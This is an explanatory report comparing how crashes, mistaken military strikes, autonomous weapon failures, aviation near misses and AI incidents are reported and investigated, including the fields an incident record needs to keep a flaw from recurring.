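The American carmakers' proposal for a five-second window comes from UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, which their association presents as the European practice. The regulation requires a manufacturer to notify the authority that approved the vehicle of any "safety-critical occurrence" if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds. Manufacturers must do this "as soon as practical", whereas the American order allows five days. They must report only occurrences they become aware of, so a company in Ford's position could miss a fatal crash under either rule.

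The two systems also differ in what a regulator can do with a report. European authorities approve a car model before anyone can sell it, so a report goes to an office that has already examined the design. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA generally intervenes only after a problem appears.

A UN working party has drafted a global regulation for self-driving cars, and in 2026 NHTSA asked for public comments to help it decide on the American position. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. China is the hardest country to assess from outside, because its government publishes no crash data.

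## How do armed forces investigate mistaken strikes, and do they learn from them?

An armed force that kills the wrong people usually investigates itself and decides how much of the result to publish, whereas a company whose robotaxi puts a pedestrian in hospital must tell an American regulator within five days. The United States is one of very few countries whose military reports publicly on the civilians it kills, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

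### From an allegation to a finding

Congress requires the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, to report on civilian casualties every year. The department's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 also explains how the military investigates them.

An allegation of civilian harm can come from an aircrew, a journalist, a campaign group or a relative of the dead. At the regional command, a team called a civilian harm assessment cell first establishes when and where the harm happened, whether it included deaths or injuries, and whether US forces may have caused it. Staff then look for a US operation that matches the allegation. If they can't find one, they may recommend closing the case.

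If they find a match, the cell or another unit carries out an assessment. Nobody directly involved in the strike may take part. The assessors can use drone video, intelligence, news reports, social media and witness interviews. They then decide whether US forces "more likely than not" killed or injured civilians. To conclude that they did, the assessors need a reason to believe it and no stronger reason to believe the opposite. A criminal court would demand far stronger proof.

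The earlier matching step may be harder to pass. A villager may know exactly who died but not the coordinates or the time, so the department tells its staff to search a wide enough area and period to allow for this. A match also depends on complete military records.

A commander can order a fuller "command investigation" if the assessment leaves questions open, the case is complicated, or somebody may have committed misconduct. Staff can also reopen old cases. US Africa Command had acknowledged that a 2018 air strike near El Burr, Somalia, killed a woman and a child. It reviewed the strike again after civil society groups supplied new information. In 2025, after studying the video with new methods and interviewing more people, it concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The correction came seven years after the strike, by which time many of the people who planned it had probably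 moved to other jobs.

Commanders may offer money to victims or their families. The law doesn't require these payments, and the department treats them as an expression of sympathy, not as compensation or an admission of wrongdoing.

The public sees little of the evidence. The military keeps its assessments private, and Congress receives a short paragraph on each accepted case. Even after the Kabul strike, the inspector general's full report stayed classified.

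### 148 deaths in two strikes

The department's report on 2025 was due on 1 May 2026, according to Amnesty International USA, but became public only in August, after a leak. In it, the department accepts that US forces killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025. The strikes were part of a seven-week campaign against the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of the country's north. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the department had counted two civilians killed and two injured in all its operations in 2024.

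A strike in the capital, Sanaa, killed five people. An attack on the port of Ras Isa killed 80, and one on a migrant detention centre in Saada killed 68. The department lists all three as "air" operations, so readers can't tell whether drones or crewed aircraft carried them out. Its text on Saada also swaps the dead and the injured, giving 47 killed and 68 injured. The table must be correct, since only its death counts add up to 153.

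Outside groups count more deaths. The Intercept (2026) cites the Yemen Data Project, which records air strikes there.

| Source | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | 153 | 243 | 3 accepted, 15 still under assessment |
| Airwars | At least 224 | Not given | At least 30 |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 467 | Not given |

The department and Airwars nearly agree on the death tolls of strikes that both have examined. Airwars first estimated three or four deaths in Sanaa, fewer than the department did, and at least 84 at Ras Isa. The gap between their totals therefore comes mostly from strikes that the department has not accepted. The department's accepted and open cases in Yemen total 18, so if both count incidents in the same way, at least 12 of Airwars' 30 are neither accepted nor open.

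Airwars had referred all three accepted strikes to the military, and the 15 open cases also came from reports by non-governmental organisations. This suggests the procedure depends heavily on outsiders to identify deaths. The assessors interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the sites, because the area was contested. Visits to Houthi territory were hardly possible, but telephone interviews may have been. The department decided against payments in all three cases and gave no reason.

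The published report's most serious omission is that it gives no cause for any of the three strikes, although the department's own rules say an assessment should identify and document why civilians came to harm. Planners may have mistaken the detention centre for a military site, or they may have known what it was and attacked something nearby. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said Red Cross officials routinely visited the centre, so Central Command should have known it was off-limits. If he is right, the information that could have prevented the strike existed, as it did in Minab.

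Human Rights Watch (2026) wants investigators to treat the attacks on the port and the detention centre as possible war crimes. The department maintains that all its operations in 2025 followed its best practices for protecting civilians. Outsiders can't judge either position without knowing what the planners believed.

The totals also depend on who counts as a civilian. The department excludes people it considers to have lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. US Southern Command, which attacked boats that it said belonged to "narco-terrorists", reported no civilian casualties. An anonymous official told The Intercept that the claims about the boats had "absolutely no credibility".

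### What an accident board does differently

The NTSB investigates crashes without assigning blame, and it belongs neither to the carmaker nor to the agency that regulates carmakers.

| | Civilian harm assessment | Command investigation | Independent accident board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | A commander | A commander | The board |
| Main question | Did US forces probably harm civilians? | What happened, and did anyone commit misconduct? | What caused the accident, and how can others prevent a repeat? |
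| Who approves the findings | A commander | A commander | The board |
| What the public usually sees | A paragraph in the annual report | A summary or redacted pages, if anything | A full report with recommendations |

The commander's role is the main weakness of the military procedure. The officer who approves an assessment may also command the forces that carried out the strike, and can return the assessment with "additional guidance". This may improve the assessment, but nobody outside the military can check whether it does.

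An outside board couldn't visit Saada either, and much of the evidence about strikes is secret. The department is right that it can use intelligence and planning data that campaign groups don't have. But an outside board could use investigators with security clearances, so secrecy doesn't justify letting a commander approve findings about his own forces.

Armed forces already know how to investigate without assigning blame. When a US Air Force aircraft crashes, including a drone, a safety board looks for the cause solely to prevent another crash, and it can promise witnesses confidentiality. The department mentions no such promise in its account of how it investigates civilian deaths. Drone crews may therefore be able to speak more freely about a crash than about a strike that killed civilians.

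### Israel, Nigeria and Mali

Israel's military has a permanent fact-finding body that passes its findings to the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. Four days after the attack on World Central Kitchen's cars, the military disclosed that the convoy's plans had not been passed on, a specific fault that could be corrected. That is more than the Pentagon has published about Saada in over a year. But the investigators belonged to the military, and four days gave them very little time to test the drone team's account. The case may also be atypical, because most of the dead were foreigners whose governments were demanding answers.

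Nigeria relied more on discipline. In 2024, its defence headquarters announced that two officers would face a court martial over the bombing of Tudun Biri. A court martial can establish whether an officer disobeyed orders, but it isn't designed to find out why troops mistook a religious gathering for bandits, or whether another crew would make the same mistake.

In October 2026, a Malian military drone struck near the town of Hassi Laghdaf, close to the Mauritanian border. Tilla Ag Zeini, a local human rights official, told the Associated Press that bombs had hit two tents in a Tuareg camp and killed 13 people, including women and children, as they slept. The army said it had confirmed the target and hit terrorists gathered under cover.

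The army took it as a sign of guilt that the men had hidden motorcycles away from their meeting place. Ag Zeini said the motorcycles belonged to a civilian family. Militants in the region use motorcycles, but many other people do too, which makes the motorcycles weak evidence unless the army knew something more about their owners.

A separatist armed group published photographs and a list of the dead, but the group is at war with the army, and the Associated Press could not immediately verify the photographs. No independent investigator has established who was in the tents. The drone's video and the intelligence behind the strike could help, but the army controls both.

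### The plan of 2022

The United States tried to build a system for learning from its mistakes. In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, drawing on nine earlier studies of civilian harm. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) examined what happened to the plan.

| Part of the plan | Purpose | What happened |
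|---|---|---|
| Instruction 3000.17, December 2023 | Common rules for preventing, assessing and recording civilian harm | Under review until the end of 2026 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Train and advise commands, and collect lessons | Lost many of its staff and leaders |
| Shared database | Record every incident in the same form | The Army stopped paying for it before it entered service |
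| Red-team school | Train people to challenge a target's identification | The first course ran in 2023; the Army later gave up the training |
| Steering committee | Oversee the plan | Had not met since December 2024, as of September 2025 |

Several of these measures addressed failures described in earlier sections. The inspector general who reviewed the Kabul strike had recommended red teams, and the Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training to counter cognitive bias. A shared database might have shown that several commands were making the same error.

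The plan had some problems before anyone cut it. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives (the inspector general gives both figures) but had fully completed none. The steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. People who tested the database found it unusable.

The inspector general also found that the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, had not specified how certain intelligence must be before a commander can claim "positive identification" of a target. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for standard terms for levels of certainty. That may be a fair reading of the plan, but without a required level of certainty, one command can strike on evidence that another would reject.

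In 2024, Congress's auditors recommended that the department set goals and measures for the plan's effect, but the department rejected the recommendation. This makes it difficult to prove that the plan saved lives or that cutting it led to more deaths.

### Why the Pentagon cut it

In February 2025, soon after Pete Hegseth became defense secretary, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the head of the Army each proposed abolishing or greatly shrinking the centre. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the 2023 instruction. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. By April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision, but much of the work had stopped.

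ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that before the cuts, Hegseth asked his top commanders to choose between losing 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, the option that preserved the most, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command, which had 16 people on this work and said it needed at least nine, was left with one. Staff across the department fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, though Politico reports that fewer than 40 remained.

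The department has given several reasons. Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the programme "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He has spoken publicly against "overbearing rules of engagement". The Army called the programme redundant, presumably because lawyers and targeting staff already check strikes. According to a summary of Politico's report on the Czech news site natoaktual.cz, the Pentagon also described the changes as a review that would move these functions directly into the combat commands.

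Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department had developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining civilian protection work. A defense official claimed that Maven offered civilians a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*.

The remaining checks did not stop the attack on the school in Minab, which weakens the argument about redundancy. Moving staff into the commands is sensible because people there are closer to decisions, but Central Command instead lost 15 of its 16 such staff. Maven is also a doubtful replacement, given how some staff relied on it before the attack.

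Central Command argued that the programme made its forces more lethal as well as safer, because it reduced misidentification. A missile that hits a school by mistake can't be used against a military target. Saving money can't have been the main reason for the cuts. ProPublica puts the cost of this work at around $80 million before the cuts, while the Yemen campaign had cost more than $1 billion by the end of April 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

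Critics also blame the cuts for particular deaths, which is harder to establish. The cuts were only beginning when US forces attacked Ras Isa and Saada, and the department hasn't disclosed what the planners of either attack knew. The cuts more plausibly contributed to the deaths at Minab, though a fully staffed team might also have trusted the file on the school.

Some critics also claim more about the law than the evidence supports. The Department of Defense's inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the department "may not comply" with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires, and recommended a plan to ensure that it does. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had already replied that the plan was unnecessary because the department had appointed a responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general did not accept this, because the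 law also assigns specific tasks to that official and the centre.

In April 2026 Colby proposed a partial revival, with 70 full-time posts and the centre moved from the Army to the Joint Staff, ProPublica reports. The 70 posts amount to 35 percent of the original programme, almost exactly what most commanders had asked for a year earlier. The targeting manual, which was revised that month but not published, also contains new material on reducing civilian harm, according to NDTV.

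By August the Pentagon had not said whether it would adopt Colby's proposal. In September, allies met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States co-founded the group but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

### Autonomous weapons: tests, but no incident reports

The Pentagon regulates autonomous weapons under a separate directive, last known to have changed in January 2023. Its main safeguards apply before a weapon enters service. Three senior officials must approve the project before formal development starts. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets. Senior officials must approve the weapon again before troops receive it, and by then tests must have shown that it works in realistic conditions and that engineers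 can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways.

The Department of Defense also requires monitoring after that point. Its test director can order engineers to collect data from weapons in use, and engineers must check that software changes haven't weakened important safety features. If the algorithms or the intended targets change substantially, the senior officials must review the weapon again. These checks matter because a software update can introduce a fault, as one did in Waymo's school-bus case.

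Many weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from the testing. The exemptions cover weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks by firing at equipment such as incoming missiles. The second exemption would probably cover Patriot, which shot down two friendly jets in 2003 while its crews were supervising it. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

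The directive does not require anyone to report a failure to Congress, the public or other units that use the same weapon. Staff may record a failure through the monitoring programme, and a strike that kills civilians should lead to a civilian harm assessment. But if an autonomous drone locks on to a school bus and an operator stops it in time, no one has to tell other operators under the directive. A legislative provision recorded by ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, would require the defense secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver allowing a weapon to skip the reviews, but it does not cover later failures.

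On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but there is no public sign of a new version. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' control over the use of force. Yearly reviews could also improve the directive if the reviewers have records of failures.

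CSIS wants the new version to treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Under the present rules, a program such as Maven that only helps staff choose targets does not count as a weapon, so it doesn't need the senior reviews that an autonomous drone does. The Minab case supports extending some of these reviews to such programs, whether or not they are called weapons.

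International rules are further away. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to produce a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed working towards a nonbinding agreement over five years, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

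## What must an incident record contain to stop a flaw from recurring?

People who want to keep a machine from failing twice in the same way usually take aviation as their model, because an airline pilot who nearly flies into a hill can report it in confidence, and crews at other airlines may soon hear about it. American troops who stop an autonomous weapon just in time don't have to warn other units.

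### What aviation does with a near miss

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe what nearly went wrong, and NASA removes their names before passing anything on. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, usually won't penalise people for an accidental violation they reported within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

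When the NTSB investigates an airline crash, the airline and the manufacturer supply experts, but the board alone decides on the cause. The board tracks its recommendations until it closes them, and publishes whether each response was acceptable. The FAA can go further and issue an "airworthiness directive", which orders every owner of a type of aircraft to inspect or repair it by a deadline. Owners who ignore the order can't legally fly the aircraft, whereas American drivers can usually keep driving a car after ignoring a recall.

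Flying has become much safer, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from reporting. The FAA estimates that the risk of dying on an American airliner fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. During that time, a joint government and industry team was using shared data to choose safety measures, but airlines were also buying better aircraft. Similarly, the TWA crash led both to incident reporting and to an FAA requirement for an alarm that warns crews of approaching ground, so nobody can say how many later crews each one saved. The reports can't settle this because, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) points out, NASA itself warns against using them to estimate how often something happens.

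A software flaw also caused two fatal crashes in aviation, killing 346 people in total. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed after its software, acting on readings from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, but the aircraft kept flying with the same software. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in much the same way. The FAA's order came quickly and covered every aircraft of the type, but it relied on pilots to compensate for the flaw, much as Uber relied on its safety driver.

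### Two collections built from the news

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has no widely used near-miss system. It does have public collections of incidents. The engineer Sean McGregor modelled the best known, the AI Incident Database, on aviation. In a 2021 paper he proposed it as a tool to help product managers, risk officers and engineers avoid other people's mistakes. According to the database, a research assistant gathered many of its early entries by opening promising links on the first three pages of Google results.

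The other large collection belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. It relies far more on software, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters cases | Anyone can submit one; human editors review it | Language models pick out cases automatically |
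| Sources | Mostly English-language news | A service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day |
| Duplicates | Editors group reports of one event under one number | A language model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries |
| Causes | Several classification schemes, none of which covers every entry | A language model explains why the event counts; nobody investigates |
| Size | Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026 | About 17,000 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026 |

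Neither total measures how dangerous AI is. The OECD also lists "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. In September 2026 these included a bank chief's warning about AI and an argument over the future of Bitcoin. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and removed duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents that were not in the other databases it used.

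The AI Incident Database's totals depend on where its editors look. Reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search older local coverage, where he found a cluster of Kosovo cases (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). Entries also differ greatly in how many events they cover. One entry covers at least 13 cases of Waymos driving into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) found that some entries contain hundreds of cases of a given harm and others only one. The database also has a category for "variants", later events that resemble a known incident in cause and harm (*Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025). These may be the most useful entries for prevention, because a variant is a sign that the flaw has come back.

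The OECD's entries can miss the cause of an incident because the OECD adds articles to an event for only four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate event. The NTSB published its findings on the Tempe crash 20 months after Herzberg's death. Under its present method, the OECD would probably never have added those findings to the original entry.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They accepted the criticism that the database falls short of its original aim, because news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid the same mistake. The database's editors had begun to tag official responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found only five that were official and proactive, and none explained what the company had learned or would do differently.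 They mention the Tempe crash as an exception, since one researcher identified 24 sources of risk from public reports about it. But he could draw on official investigations, which most entries lack.

Kumar and colleagues used a stricter method to record incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a database. Each of their 487 records must have a source and a verbatim quotation, and they mark a field as missing if the source doesn't settle it. They still had to leave out any analysis of whether safeguards had worked because too few sources covered it, and a better form can't fix that when only the company has the facts.

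They compared their registry with a published set of 1,054 security tests for agents, all of which involve an attacker. The registry contained 92 failures that involved no attack. A developer who relied on those tests alone would have missed that whole class of failure, just as Uber's engineers failed to account for people crossing between junctions.

### What the entries on AI drones can establish

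A language model writes the summaries in the OECD's entries on armed drones, and the entries contain errors that a reader could easily miss. The drone in Zaporizhzhia hit an apartment building, but the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* reports that it "selected and struck" a petrol station, which it never reached. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) calls the Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar the first "confirmed" case of AI systems killing people in combat, although Kyiv has not confirmed it.

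When several articles repeat one claim, it can also look like several separate claims. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* lists six Ukrainian articles from one week in September 2025, and three of their headlines credit the same commentator. Its summary mentions attacks on people at markets but gives no town, date or casualty count.

In the OECD's *AI-Guided Drones Cause Mass Destruction in Ukraine-Russia Conflict* (2026), the language model classified the drones as AI systems because attack drones are "typically AI-enabled". This was a poor assumption because the New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, reported that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

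Such entries can establish that journalists reported an attack, roughly when it happened, and which weapon they thought was involved. This is enough for an investigator to know where to look, but it can't show who chose the target or what the software detected. The Zaporizhzhia and V2U entries contain no software version, technical cause or repair. The AI Incident Database uses more careful wording, including both "purportedly" and "reportedly" in the title of its entry on the school in Minab, but this doesn't help an engineer repair a flaw either.

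### The fields of a useful record

To stop a flaw from recurring, engineers have to find and repair every machine that has it, then check that the repair works. The incident record should give the software version, which identifies the affected machines, as it did when Waymo traced its school-bus fault to a single update. It should also describe the operating conditions, which show where the flaw is dangerous. It needs separate fields for what the sensors detected and how the software labelled it, because better radar would not have helped Herzberg. The record should also state the exposure, who could have intervened and how much time they had.

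*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD's reporting form, which has 29 fields. Only seven are mandatory: title, description, the AI's link to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, type of harm and severity. The software version, the degree of autonomy and any action taken are optional. The form records exposure only through broad categories such as "pilot project", and it has no field for a test of the repair. Perset and colleagues designed the form to help governments compare incidents, not to guide repairs, and they suggest that others could make more of its fields mandatory.

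The European Commission's draft template is closer to what an engineer needs. Sidhu and colleagues report that it includes software and firmware versions, and that companies initially give only a likely cause, leaving the root cause for a final report. This is sensible because companies seldom know the cause in the first few days, and a wrong early answer can mislead readers.

The table shows completed incident records for Tempe and Zaporizhzhia. An extra field, essential for weapons, lists what people had decided beforehand.

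| Field | Tempe, 18 March 2018 | Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Uber's test system on a Volvo XC90, as it ran that day | Molniya drone with an Nvidia computer; version unknown |
| Operating conditions | Dry, lit street at night, within Uber's limits | City district with apartment buildings; developers' limits unknown |
| What people had decided | To test on this route with one safety driver | To send the drone to a petrol station |
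| What the sensors detected | An object, 5.6 seconds before impact | Unknown |
| How the software labelled it | Vehicle, bicycle or "other", never pedestrian | Unknown; it was probably looking for propane tanks |
| Who could intervene | The safety driver, who was looking down | Apparently nobody after launch |
| Exposure | About 50,000 trips on the route; encounters with people crossing between junctions unknown | About six drones in the group; total flights unknown |
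| Cause | Software discarded tracking history and did not expect people to cross there; weak oversight | Drone failed to clear a building; reason unknown |
| Repair | Uber kept the history, removed the one-second delay and left the factory braking on | Unknown |
| Test of the repair | New software braked earlier on the crash data; results on unfamiliar crossings unknown | Unknown |

The Tempe record is nearly complete because a board with legal powers had the car's data. Its weakest field is exposure, meaning how often the software was in the situation it couldn't handle. The number of trips is a poor measure of this, so nobody can calculate the software's failure rate in that situation.

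In the Zaporizhzhia case, the drone's training may help explain the error. A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the developers had trained the drone in virtual reality to track specific objects. If so, an investigator would want to know whether the virtual scenes included tall buildings next to the target. Neither side could complete the incident record alone. Ukraine has the wreckage but not the training scenes, which Russia holds. Russia probably has no record of the drone's last seconds, because the drone apparently had no radio link.

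Repairing the software here might only help the drone reach the petrol station it was sent to attack. For a weapon, the choice of target may need correcting more urgently than the software.

### Reasons to keep records short or secret

Companies argue that detailed records would reveal trade secrets, and NHTSA lets them keep the most useful parts of their crash reports confidential, including the software version. But a version number reveals no code, and the NTSB published the labels Uber's software assigned without enabling anyone to copy the software. Some data, such as detailed sensor recordings, may deserve protection, but a regulator can hold it privately. Letting developers decide what to disclose is unlikely to work because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, they have the best information about their own systems but poor incentives to share what they find.

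Fear of lawsuits and punishment is a more serious obstacle, because an engineer who expects to see a report in court will write as little as possible. The NTSB's conclusions are kept out of damages suits, which reduces this fear, but victims can still use the underlying facts. This protection should cover honest mistakes but not false reports like Cruise's. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of them, but if only one company runs robotaxis in a city, everybody will know whose car it was.

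A duty to report every near miss could make the important cases hard to find, as they already are in the OECD's list. Sidhu and colleagues warn that wider reporting burdens both companies and authorities, especially if people have to read each report. Automatic filters help only partly. In research they cite on AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors had reported 38 percent of the incidents. Regulators could ask for a few lines about every event and a full record of only some, but severity alone would be a bad way to choose. Waymo's early school-bus violations injured nobody but were among the most informative events of that year. A better reason to demand a full record would be that a problem recurred after a repair.

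Hindsight can mislead investigators even when the record is complete. Once they know that a pedestrian died, the software's classification of that pedestrian as a "bicycle" looks like an obvious warning, though the software may have corrected the same mistake many times without harm. They may then recommend a repair that suits that crash but few others. A timeline of the information available to the software and the people at each moment reduces this risk. So does testing the repair on events that the engineers did not use to design it.

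### Records that armies won't publish

The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to the authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 in other cases. They don't have to report near misses. The act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is better suited to regulating weapons. A drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia would therefore not trigger a report. The act also leaves cars largely to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval, so its reporting duty mostly doesn't apply to them either.

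Armed forces have a good reason for some of this secrecy, because an enemy who learns that a drone mistakes a certain shape for a tank can build that shape. This justifies classifying the record, but not keeping it from other units or allies. Britain's air force, for example, needed to know how broad the Patriot's classification rule was. Allies could share a classified record that includes the software version, the conditions, the wrong label and the repair, but leaves out the location and the intelligence sources. The main obstacle to sharing may be embarrassment, which is a much weaker reason for secrecy.

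The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a precedent for agreements between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it after a series of dangerous encounters. It set rules for their warships and required naval officers to meet every year to discuss violations. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems. In September 2026, experts at a security forum in Beijing called for the United States and China to hold talks on military AI and proposed measures including hotlines, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

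These measures could keep an accident from starting a war, because one government could tell the other that its drone had malfunctioned. They would do much less for civilians. The 1972 agreement governed how ships behaved near each other and did not oblige either navy to explain a technical fault. Two countries already at war, such as Russia and Ukraine, have even less reason to explain one.

### Does reporting change what developers do?

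To look for signs that companies respond to AI incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings to the US stock-market regulator, which must disclose risks that matter to investors. Companies revised their description of the risk to refer to the particular technology, product or harm in only 23 cases. They reported 33 of the incidents themselves.

Tesla did better than most companies. It had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents, and after a fatal crash it named Full Self-Driving in its July 2022 filing. But companies write filings for investors and may repair a product without mentioning it there. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after one dragged a woman. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes like this to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to disclosure in filings.

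They also cite two cases in which publicity seemed to change behaviour. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after independent auditors published them. In both cases, outsiders had a number for each company and could check later whether it had improved. News-based collections rarely provide such a number. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating harm and exposure separately, and they rank vehicle crash filings among the strongest sources for this. They advise analysts to give no estimate when the evidence can't support even a rough one, which for now is the right advice for autonomous drones.
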